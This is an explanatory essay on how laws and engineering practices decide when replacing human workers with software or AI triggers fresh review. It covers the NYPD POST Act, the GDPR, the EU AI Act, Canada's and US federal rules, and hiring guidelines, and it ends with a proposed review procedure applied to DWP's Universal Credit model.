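New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the city's police department (NYPD) to publish an "impact and use policy" for its surveillance technologies. Each policy must describe what the technology can do, the rules for using it, how long the police keep the data and who else can get the data.

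The police must post a draft policy for a new technology at least 90 days before they start using it. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner then has up to 45 days to consider the comments and publish the final policy. If the police only acquire "enhancements" to a technology they already have, or use it in a new way, they can publish an addendum to the existing policy without a waiting period or public comment.

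People outside the police can object to a tool before officers use it only if the tool counts as new. The commissioner makes the final decision either way, so the act can't stop a purchase.

In April 2021 the police published 36 policies, many of them for broad categories of equipment. One covered "situational awareness cameras", which let officers look into a dangerous place before they enter. The policy mentioned Digidog, a four-legged, 70-pound robot made by Boston Dynamics that the police had leased. The city gave up the robot that month after a public backlash.

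Two years later Mayor Eric Adams announced that Digidog was back. The police had bought two, and they introduced four other tools in 2023:

- K5, a 400-pound robot that patrolled the Times Square subway station.
- StarChase, a launcher that sticks a GPS tracker onto a fleeing car.
- A phone app that collects and compares fingerprints.
- A phone app that shows what police databases contain about the place its camera is pointed at.

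The police published no new policy for any of the five tools. They wrote addenda for four of them but not for Digidog, because the camera policy already mentioned it. A police spokesperson told City & State in *NYPD may be violating police surveillance transparency law* that the tools announced that day were "enhancements to these existing technologies". At a city council hearing that December, the police said that one surveillance technology can come in many types of equipment and models, and that the act doesn't require a separate policy and comment period for each.

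The police have a point, because the public would learn very little from a 90-day wait for every new camera model. But they could count almost any purchase as an enhancement by defining a technology broadly enough. The city's inspector general for the police had warned about this in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2022), which recommended a separate policy for each technology. The police rejected 14 of its 15 recommendations.

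The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) presents the inspector general's review of the five tools. According to the report, technologies may share a policy only if they are "substantially similar in capability and manner of use" and the policy names each one. A new device needs no new policy if an existing one describes everything it can do.

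Digidog failed this test. Each new robot had thermal cameras and an arm that could open doors and lift about 24 pounds. The police had also bought a hazardous-gas sensor and a laser scanner that maps rooms in 3D. The camera policy didn't mention these abilities in connection with Digidog. It also reported no known health and safety issues, although the manufacturer's manuals warned of broken bones, amputated fingers and death. The manufacturer advised against using the robot in homes, but the police had sent one into a residential building in July 2023.

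The published policy also left out a rule that might have reassured the public. An internal police guide banned officers from arming the robot.

The inspector general agreed with the police that the other four tools were enhancements or new uses of existing technology, so addenda were enough. StarChase, for example, collects the same location data as the GPS trackers the police already had, and the only new part is how the police attach it. But the policies lacked details that the act requires, such as how long the police keep data from the two phone apps.

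A comparison of devices can also miss whether a judge approved the tracking beforehand. The police need a search warrant for their other GPS trackers. They don't need one for StarChase in the limited circumstances where they use it, though the data may be the same. The phrase "manner of use" could have covered this difference, but the inspector general instead treated it as something the police should have disclosed in the addendum.

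### New York changes the test

The City Council changed the rule in *Local Law 56 of 2025* (2025), and the police now need a new policy for any "new and distinct" surveillance technology. Technologies are distinct if they differ in function. The law's examples include cameras attached to autonomous robots, so K5, which the inspector general had accepted as an enhancement, would now probably need its own policy. If a new tool has the same function as an old one but a different manufacturer, a different product name or a substantially different form, the police have to update the existing policy.

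Routine software updates and hardware replacements do not require a new policy or an addendum, as long as they "do not materially alter surveillance functions or capabilities".

On February 4, 2026, the police moved Digidog and two other robots into a separate policy, NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), because of their "differing functionality". StarChase, a system of GPS trackers that police fire at vehicles, also seems to have its own policy now. The NYPD's list of policies describes both policies as "de-grouped" from older ones and gives no comment period for either. In April, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026), from the New York City Department of Investigation, listed the Digidog recommendation as fully implemented. The public got a proper description of Digidog almost three years after the mayor's announcement, apparently with no new chance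 to comment.

Publishing a policy also doesn't establish that a tool works well. Facial recognition has had its own policy since 2021. In April 2025 the police used it in a public lewdness case and arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says they were looking for a man of 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody before the case against him was dismissed, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026). The inspector general's latest report, from November 2026, mentions the case. It found that the police largely complied with the POST Act but had weaknesses in their facial recognition policies and procedures.

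The act requires the police to compare a new tool with the tools they have already disclosed, not with the officers whose work it takes over. The act covers a robot that enters a flat in an officer's place because the robot has cameras and microphones. Software that drafts reports from body-camera audio would be harder to classify because, although it processes audio, the police could call it routine office equipment, which the act exempts, or an enhancement to the cameras.

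### Europe's data protection law and changes in risk

The GDPR covers far more tasks than the POST Act. Article 35(1) requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article mentions new technologies in particular. The organisation has to consider the planned processing, including its scope, context and purpose, but it doesn't have to find that the new system is riskier than the staff were.

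Some kinds of processing always require an assessment, including systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The benefits office's nightly scoring probably qualifies, at least if an investigation can delay a family's payments. The office would still need an assessment if a caseworker made the final decision, because the decision doesn't have to be based solely on automated processing.

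The office would have to describe the scoring, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected that profiling every applicant was disproportionate, and an objection like that belongs in this assessment. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the office must consult the data protection authority before it starts scoring.

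The main weakness is that the organisation decides for itself whether the risk is high. A manager who believes the software does the same job as the caseworkers may never begin an assessment. Nobody outside would notice, because the GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish their assessments. A company that wrongly skips an assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only if an authority learns of the omission.

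Article 35(11) comes closer to comparing risk profiles. It requires an organisation to review its processing against the earlier assessment at least when the risk changes. Suppose an agency uses a program to check the 20,000 most suspicious files and then extends it to a million. The program, data and purpose stay the same, but far more people will receive a wrong letter, so the agency has to carry out a review.

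This works only if there was an earlier assessment, and an old manual process may never have had one. European data protection authorities addressed much of this problem in guidelines they adopted in 2017. Under these guidelines, existing processing that is likely to create a high risk needs an assessment once its risks have changed, for example because a new technology is now in use.

### Using old files for a new purpose

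Article 6(4) of the GDPR concerns changes of purpose rather than changes of risk. Suppose the benefits office wants to train its model on ten years of files. Families supplied that information to get a payment, but the office would now use it to predict which other families will be overpaid. Unless the families consent or a suitable law permits the new use, the office has to decide whether the two purposes are compatible.

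The article lists five things to consider: any link between the purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. The office could argue that paying benefits and preventing wrong payments are closely linked. A family could answer that it never expected information about its divorce or illness to count against strangers.

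Replacing caseworkers with software doesn't trigger this test if the software only uses each family's data to decide that family's case. Training a model on the same data may trigger it, even if caseworkers still make every decision. Much depends on how broadly the office described its original purpose. If it told families it would use their data "to administer benefits", it can present almost any new use as part of that purpose.

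Police forces in the EU mostly follow a separate directive when they investigate crime. It also requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing.

### The EU AI Act's list of uses

The EU's AI Act imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. For many systems, that label depends on whether Annex III of the act lists their use. The list includes filtering job applications, evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits, and several kinds of police work. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must manage risks, test the systems and put them through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the act's requirements. Deployers, the organisations that use them, have duties such as human oversight.

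These duties don't apply yet. A regulation that amended the act came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for AI in regulated products such as toys, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the Annex III uses and on August 2, 2028 for the regulated products.

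A list is easier to apply than a test of how much a task has changed. An employer that uses an AI system for initial CV screening can see that filtering applications is on the list, regardless of how well its recruiters did it. But a list can't show whether the system is better than the recruiters, and it leaves out harmful uses that nobody thought to include.

The act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it wouldn't apply to a European copy of Robodebt or Colorado's benefits system, even though both harmed large numbers of people. The GDPR would still apply to such copies.

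Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
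- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating or indexing files before somebody assesses them.

The exemptions concerning finished work and earlier decision patterns apply only when a person has already done the main work, so an organisation that replaces that person loses both. This is one of the few points in the AI Act where the former human process matters.

No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour, health or work performance. So an employer can't exempt an applicant's suitability score as "preparatory" just because a recruiter looks at it afterwards. The hospital's software that only looks up nurses' registration numbers is much more likely to qualify for exemption as performing a narrow procedural task.

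The provider makes this judgement and has to document it. Providers have an incentive to describe their products as helpers for recruiters, because doing so avoids most of the cost of compliance. Whether that description is accurate may depend on the customer. If a customer's recruiters have only two minutes per applicant, the "preparatory" step may determine the outcome in most cases.

### Changes to an AI system already in use

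Once a high-risk system is in use, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts.

Suppose a company sells a model that ranks job applicants. It documents in advance that it will retrain the model every three months on new data, and states how far the results may shift. Retraining within those limits isn't a substantial modification, but rebuilding the model to analyse applicants' voices as well probably is. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if a customer uses an interview-scheduling tool to rank applicants.

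In all these cases, the changed AI system is compared with the version that somebody previously assessed. Recruiters never had a conformity assessment, so replacing them with an AI system can't be a substantial modification.

Article 111 creates an even larger gap for older systems. If a system is already on the market or in use when the high-risk duties begin, those duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private employers have no such deadline. An employer could install a CV-ranking system in November 2027, with ten recruiters checking its results. The following year, the employer could dismiss all ten and use the same system for five times as many applications. The task's risks would be very different, but the high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply because the system's design would be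 unchanged.

One practical reason for this exemption is that companies bought systems under the old law, and making all of them comply immediately would be costly and perhaps impossible. But because the exemption depends on the system's design, it still covers an old system when the organisation changes everything around it.

For public bodies, Article 27 partly fills the gap. Before they first use most of the listed high-risk systems, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. These points cover much of the six properties, including volume and means of correction. The body must update the assessment if any of these points changes, but it doesn't have to find out how often its staff made mistakes before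 it used the system.

### Canada's comparison with human judgement

Canada's federal government compares the system with human decision-making, as managers would probably expect. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making defines an automated decision system as technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. The definition expressly includes rule-based systems, so coding an existing handbook into software can be enough to meet it.

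A federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before it puts such a system into operation. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. Its questions cover whether the system will replace a decision a person would otherwise make, and whether that decision requires judgement or discretion. Higher levels require more safeguards, and at the two highest, a person must make the final decision.

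The department has to update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. If the department first uses a program to help officials with simple claims and later extends it to disputed ones, the wider scope requires an update even if the code stays the same.

The directive still doesn't require a department to test the system against its staff on the same cases. Departments also complete the questionnaire themselves, so one that misunderstands how its staff use discretion can give wrong answers in good faith. Australia's aged care department argued that assessors exercised judgement when they filled in the tool. An official who believed that might answer that the software replaced no judgement. The directive applies only to federal bodies, not to provinces, cities or private employers.

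### American federal agencies

The US government's main rule for its own agencies' use of AI is M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It concerns "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. It also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including decisions about benefits, hiring and some police work. An agency can treat a listed use as not high-impact if it documents why the use doesn't meet the definition.

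An agency must test a high-impact AI system and complete an impact assessment before using it. It must then monitor the results, train the staff who work with the system, and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices. They had to stop using systems that did not comply, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

A system still meets the definition if a human reviews its output, so an agency can't avoid the duties just by having an official sign each decision. It can still argue that a score was only one of many factors, not a principal basis for the decision. That dispute would resemble the one over SCHUFA's credit scores, and the answer should depend on how often officials depart from the score.

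Under the memo, software doesn't count as AI if people wrote all its rules, or if it learns only to repeat an observed practice exactly as people carried it out. The second exclusion is very close to the like-for-like assumption. Read strictly, it covers hardly any modern model. The essay-grading model, for example, mostly agreed with teachers but did not grade as they did. But an agency that believes its model copies its staff may think the exclusion applies.

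Like the Canadian directive, the memo binds only federal agencies. The Colorado benefits system would fall outside it both because it is a state system and because it runs on coded rules.

### Hiring tests and unequal pass rates

American employment law has a much older trigger for review, which depends on a selection method's results rather than its technology. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines cover any procedure an employer uses to make employment decisions, from written tests to casual interviews, so they apply to both recruiters and software.

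Under the guidelines, an employer has to justify a procedure if it has an "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group. As a rule of thumb, this exists when a group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the rate of the group that does best. Smaller gaps can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if the numbers are too small. Two invented companies that replace recruiters with software show what the rule compares:

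| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, recruiters | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100% |
| Company A, software | 50 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 82% |
| Company B, recruiters | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60% |
| Company B, software | 50 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 76% |

The rule of thumb compares women's selection rate with men's under the current procedure, not the current procedure with the old one. Women do worse at Company A after the switch, but their selection rate is still above 80% of men's, so the rule doesn't require a justification. At Company B they do better, but their rate is still below 80% of men's, so the company has to justify its software. It should already have justified its recruiters' method.

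An employer justifies a procedure by validating it, which means showing that it is related to the job. One way is to show that people who score higher later perform better at work. Another is to show that the test fairly samples the work, as a typing test does for a typist. Showing that a model agrees with recruiters' past choices wouldn't be enough, because those choices may have had little to do with performance.

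The employer can rely on a vendor's validation study if the study meets the guidelines' standards and concerns a sufficiently similar job. Advertising and a product's reputation don't count. The employer should also look for equally valid alternatives with less adverse impact. If the recruiters' interviews predicted performance as well as the software does and excluded fewer women, the interviews are preferable under the guidelines. The employer may therefore have to compare the software with the old human process, but only after unequal results have triggered the duty to validate.

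A validation study has no fixed expiry date. Employers have to consider whether the job and the labour market have changed since the study was done. Applicants' use of AI to write their letters could be such a change.

An employer can face a discrimination claim over software that handles only one stage of hiring, even if the final hiring results look balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a test that screens out a disproportionate share of one group at an earlier stage.

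The trigger now matters less in practice. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal results. But Congress wrote the employer's duty to justify such results into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so applicants can still sue whatever the agencies do. The guidelines also don't cover age or disability, which are central to the case against Workday.

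### Which rules a replacement triggers

The table below assumes that staff previously did the task without software that scored or ranked people, and that the organisation falls within each rule's territory and sector.

| Rule | Trigger | What the organisation compares the new system with | Does replacing staff with AI trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST Act, New York City | A new and distinct surveillance technology | Technologies the police have already disclosed | Only if the AI is a surveillance technology with a new function |
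| GDPR, Article 35(1) | Processing likely to create a high risk | Nothing earlier; it judges the planned processing itself | Usually, if the AI evaluates people for important decisions |
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | A change in risk | The processing and risks in the earlier assessment | Yes, if an assessment exists and the risk has changed |
| GDPR, Article 6(4) | Use of personal data for a new purpose | The purpose for which it collected the data | Not by itself, but training on old files may |
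| EU AI Act, Annex III and Article 6(3) | A listed use with no exemption | A list of uses | Yes for listed uses, with duties from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | An unplanned change affecting compliance, or a new intended purpose | The AI system as previously assessed | No, because nobody assessed the staff under the act |
| EU AI Act, Article 111 | A significant design change to an older system | The system's design when the duties began | No, and later staff cuts don't trigger it either |
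| Canada's directive | A system that assists or replaces official judgement | The human decision-maker's role | Yes, including with rule-based software |
| US memo M-25-21 | AI output as a principal basis for significant decisions | A definition and a list of presumed uses | Yes for high-impact uses, but not with purely rule-based software |
| US Uniform Guidelines | Adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group | Pass rates of different groups under the same procedure | Only if the new procedure's results are unequal enough |

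## Deciding whether a replacement needs fresh review

Few of those laws require an organisation to compare a new system with the people it replaces, so managers who want to know whether a task has changed mostly have to find out for themselves. Chemical plants and railways have faced a similar problem for decades, because they replace parts all the time and can't investigate every replacement.

Before changing equipment or procedures, American plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must set out the technical basis for the change and consider its effect on safety. This requirement, in section 1910.119 of the federal workplace safety rules (Office of the Federal Register, *Title 29 CFR*, 2020), exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification".

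Suppose a valve wears out, and the specification calls for a certain size, pressure rating and alloy. A new valve that meets all three requirements is a replacement in kind, even if a different company made it. A valve in a cheaper alloy isn't, even if it fits, because the chemical it carries might corrode it.

The North Carolina Department of Labor's *STD 01-14-001* applies the same idea to welding torches under another rule. A torch with a new tip stays approved if the tip matches the specifications the original had when a laboratory approved the torch. Because each new tip is compared with the approved one, not the previous one, a series of slightly different tips can't drift far from the original.

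Deciding that a change is too small to review is itself a review, because nobody can know that a valve qualifies for the exemption without checking it. The exemption would save no work if that check took a full investigation, and anyone who wanted to avoid a review could claim it if the check required no evidence. It works for valves because an engineer can compare two data sheets, which takes much less work than figuring out how the whole plant would behave.

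European railways have a rule for changes that no data sheet can settle. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that proposes a change affecting safety uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. It considers six criteria:

- Consequence of failure: the worst credible outcome, allowing for safety barriers outside the system.
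- Novelty: whether the change is new to the railway sector or to the company.
- Complexity: how complicated the change is.
- Monitoring: whether the company would be unable to watch the changed system and step in.
- Reversibility: whether it would be unable to go back to the old system.
- Accumulated changes: what the change amounts to together with recent ones that the company judged insignificant.

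A company that finds a change insignificant can use its own safety methods, but it must document its reasons for that decision. A significant change requires a formal risk assessment, which an independent body checks, and some significant changes must also involve the national safety authority.

Most of these criteria suit the benefits office well, but reversibility is easy to misjudge. The office can switch its software off in a minute, but if it has dismissed the caseworkers who knew how to pick files, it can't go back to the old system.

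### A caseworker has no data sheet

The comparison with valves fails because a human process seldom has a written specification. The benefits office's handbook, for example, leaves out the experienced caseworker's phone call to the family.

Staff differ from each other, whereas two valves of the same type are nearly identical. Even if an AI system's decisions differ from a caseworker's no more often than a colleague's do, they may differ for different families.

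The office can write a rough specification of the work before it replaces anyone. For a month, staff could note each judgment call they make, each departure from the handbook and each mistake a colleague catches. Two of them could read the same sample of files separately, to show how much their judgments differ. This takes time, and staff who expect to lose their jobs may not be keen to help. Without the specification, managers would be comparing the software with their own idea of the work.

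### A procedure built on the six properties

The procedure below, which no regulator prescribes, combines the six properties and the railway criteria with levels of review like those in European medicines law. Under the EU regulation on changes to authorised medicines (EUR-Lex, 2025), a minor "type IA" change has minimal or no impact on a medicine's quality, safety or efficacy, while a major "type II" change may have a significant impact.

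"No review" means the office records its answers and evidence, then goes ahead. In a limited review, it tests the property that has changed and fixes any problems it finds. In a full review, it examines the whole task afresh.

| Property and question | Evidence | No review | Limited review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases handled: will the system get the same kinds of cases as staff did? | A year of past cases, set beside those the system will get | Same kinds | A small new group of similar cases | People whom staff had no reason to check |
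| Information used: will it use or infer anything staff didn't? | All inputs, outputs and stored data | Same facts, nothing inferred | A new fact that people supplied for this task | New inferences about people, or data from another purpose |
| Rule or target: has someone with authority approved what decides the outcome? | The written rule beside the code, or the target beside the goal | Every choice follows the rule | A few gaps that a policy official can settle | An unapproved target, or a loss of discretion |
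| Errors: whom will it get wrong that staff got right? | A parallel run, with results by group | No sign of new errors in a large enough test | Few new errors, all minor and quickly reversed | Serious new errors, or errors concentrated in one group |
| Volume: how many decisions will go against people? | Last year's counts and a forecast | About as many | More, with enough staff to check them | More than staff can check |
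| Means of correction: can people get mistakes fixed as easily? | Past corrections, formal and informal, traced through the new process | As easily or more so | More slowly, but staff can still fix them | Nobody can override the result, or people must disprove it |

The most serious answer determines the level of review, because good answers on five properties don't help someone harmed by the sixth. A missing answer counts as a change until somebody supplies the evidence. As an exception, a limited review is enough for a task in which even the worst error does little harm, such as software sorting the office's post when the worst outcome is a letter arriving a day late.

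The office should compare each change with the last version it fully reviewed. Suppose it investigates 300 households a year and raises the number by 20% every year. Each increase looks small, but after five years the office investigates almost 750.

The table leaves a lot to judgement, including what "about as many" means, so the office should choose its thresholds before it sees any results. The manager whose budget depends on the software shouldn't fill in the answers. Someone who handles appeals probably knows more about how mistakes come to light.

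### A parallel run without consequences

The question about errors usually needs new evidence. A parallel run can supply it without affecting anybody if only the staff's decisions count. The office would go through these steps:

1. Write down what counts as an error, which groups to compare, and which results would stop the launch.
2. Have staff decide each case without seeing the software's answer.
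3. Investigate the cases that either of them picked, plus a random sample of those that neither did. The investigators shouldn't know who picked what.
4. Count the errors in each group, including the people whom only the software got wrong.

Suppose 5,000 files arrive during the run. Staff pick 300 and the software picks 300, and 180 files are on both lists, so the office has 420 to investigate. It also investigates 400 of the 4,580 files that neither picked. Staff would have investigated their 300 anyway, which leaves 520 extra investigations. At three hours each, those take 1,560 hours, slightly less than a year of full-time work for one person.

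The random sample is the only way to learn what both methods miss, so it is worth keeping even though most of those files will be fine. If 12 of the 400 contain an error, the office can estimate that about 137 of the 4,580 do, though the true number could easily be anywhere from 70 to 240.

A run like this always has some consequences. Investigators may need to ask a family for documents, and an office that finds a real overpayment may have a legal duty to correct it. The office can limit these consequences by working from the file where possible and not penalizing families that only the software picked.

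A trial can miss rare errors. If a serious mistake never occurs in 1,000 cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a million. A trial also can't reproduce what happens at full volume, when flags pile up, reviewers have two minutes for each one, and callers can't get through. To catch some of these effects, the office can launch in stages and measure waiting times, minutes per review and successful appeals before each increase.

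### Keeping a share of cases for people

After the launch, as Amsterdam found, the office can compare the software with human decision-making only if some people still decide cases without it. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020), the law professors David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho propose that agencies reserve a random share of cases for people to decide, which they call "prospective benchmarking".

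The office would pick some cases at random before the software scores them, and staff would decide those cases without a score. It would then check the results of both groups of cases in the same way. If the software's results get worse while the staff's stay the same, the software is probably at fault. If both get worse, the cases may have become harder. The comparison can also reveal reviewers who defer too much to the score, because staff working without it would catch errors that those reviewers let through.

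The main drawback is that the office has to keep enough skilled staff, which reduces the savings, though those staff can also take over if the software fails. The lottery is harder to defend when one method is clearly better, because the office then knowingly gives some families worse decisions. The office should decide in advance what result would end the comparison.

Reserving a small share of cases for staff also makes the estimated error rates less precise. If an office with 20,000 cases a year reserves 5%, staff decide 1,000. If they get 10% wrong and the software gets 8% wrong, the gap is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. If 100 of the reserved cases come from one group, ten staff errors would be compatible with a true error rate between about 5% and 18%.

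The reserved cases don't perfectly preserve the old process either, because the few staff who remain may be the most experienced, and they no longer face the old workload. Comparing the groups also won't reveal a harm that affects everyone, such as the closure of the phone line, or a bad target that both staff and software pursue.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already does something similar with a model that screens requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP mixes the requests the model flags as risky with a control group and removes the scores, so caseworkers review them without knowing which ones the model flagged.

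DWP found that the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk, and that it referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals. DWP could hardly have obtained these useful results without a control group. But because the control group is random, the comparison shows only that the model beats chance, not that it beats experienced staff. A model that beats chance can also save fairly little money. DWP told MPs in December 2025 that this one had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected.

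### The Universal Credit test

DWP is testing an AI model that helps select existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 19, 2026). The department says staff will make all decisions. Researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

In a DWP Targeted Case Review, an agent asks the claimant for evidence and interviews them by phone. The claimant has two weeks to send the evidence, and DWP can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. They expect millions of claimants to face one in the coming years.

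The National Audit Office explains that DWP already selected these claims automatically, using simple business rules or random selection. The model therefore isn't replacing caseworkers who read through files, and it should be compared with those rules. Staff conduct the reviews in both cases.

The old selection had become less precise as the programme grew, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025):

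| Financial year | Reviews completed | Claims with an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |

So in 2024–25 about 736,000 reviews found nothing wrong. The wider selection may not fully explain the falling share, because Universal Credit overpayments also became less common in the last of these years. In the random sample DWP uses for its annual statistics, 24% of claims contained an error, a higher share than among the reviewed claims. But the random sample counted errors as small as 10p, while the reviews were meant to find larger ones, so the difference doesn't prove that the rules did worse than chance.

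DWP has a good reason to test a better model, because it could spare many people a pointless review. If the model raised the share of reviews that find an error to 30% without changing the number of reviews, about 89,000 fewer would find nothing.

The volume need not change much either, since an agent completes only about one review a day. A claimant can still send evidence to a person, so the means of correction also look similar, but staff can't undo the selection. Someone with a correct claim has still had to find documents, sit through an interview and worry about their payments. The assurance that staff make all decisions covers only what happens to a claim after a review, not who has to go through one.

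The other properties are harder to assess from outside. It is unclear what information the model uses, which claims it selects that the rules would not have, and whether its errors fall more heavily on certain groups. It is also unclear whether its target includes underpayments, which the current reviews find as well.

DWP has been reluctant to disclose such details before. Before the present test, it released two data protection assessments about these reviews, which are discussed on the welfare advisers' forum rightsnet in *'There will always be a human intervention'*. The department blacked out one section of the first assessment completely, and in the same section of the second it left only the sentence quoted in the discussion's title. Some secrecy is reasonable, because fraudsters could use a list of the model's inputs, but publishing error rates by age or nationality would help them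 much less.

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the figures differed between protected groups. DWP gave no figures and replied that it doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This reply is compatible with the test, since a Targeted Case Review isn't a fraud investigation. But an agent who suspects fraud during a review refers the claim to investigators, so a model that selects claims for review can indirectly lead to investigations.

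The procedure calls for a full review because the public evidence doesn't answer the questions about information, target and errors. DWP may have all the answers internally, and they might justify a limited review. The department is also unusually well placed to compare the old rules with the model. Both can score the same claims at almost no cost, and agents could then review claims from each list, plus some random ones, without knowing which were which. DWP's *Background information and methodology note* describes how specially trained staff already check a random sample of benefit claims every year, so the department has people who could judge the results independently.

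### The objection from delay

Reviews take time, and the old process continues to harm people in the meantime. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) estimates that claimants lost £1.2 billion in benefits through official error in 2025–26. If a new system could halve those losses, each month of delay would cost claimants about £50 million.

The objection is also that the review is unfair, because the office has to test its software before using it but never had to test its caseworkers. A demanding review can therefore protect a bad process just because it was there first. Managers or staff who dislike the software could keep asking for more studies.

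Much of this is right, and it is a reason to measure the old process too, which a parallel run does. If staff make more errors than the software, and more serious ones, the run gives the office evidence for replacing them that it would otherwise lack. The £50 million also depends on the new system working, and nobody knows whether it will before a test. Robodebt, for example, failed even though Australia's government expected it to save money.

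Delay also depends on how much review each change gets. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) found that the department already varies its approach with the risk and uses pilots to refine new ideas before expanding them, though it could apply good practice more consistently. An office can gather most of its evidence while the developers are still working. If the old process does serious harm and the new one is easy to reverse, the office could reasonably launch early on a small share of cases and finish the review as it goes.

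Even when review is proportionate, a small council may not be able to afford 520 extra investigations. Several councils could share a parallel run, but only if their claimants and procedures are similar enough for one council's results to apply to the others.

Some replacements need very little fresh review. The National Audit Office reports that DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to take account of income from other benefits, although its own records show which benefits each claimant receives. Suppose a caseworker now looks up that income in a second system and types it into the claim, and DWP plans to have a program copy it instead. The program would handle the same claims, use the same records and apply the same rule to the same number of payments. The caseworker could still correct a wrong figure.

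The remaining risk is that the program copies the figure wrongly, perhaps by confusing two people with the same name or a weekly amount with a monthly one. The department could run it on a few thousand past claims and have someone check every figure that differs from what staff entered, which might take a few weeks. If DWP later wanted to use the same program to go through five years of old payments and send debt notices, the program would need a full review, even if nobody had changed the code.
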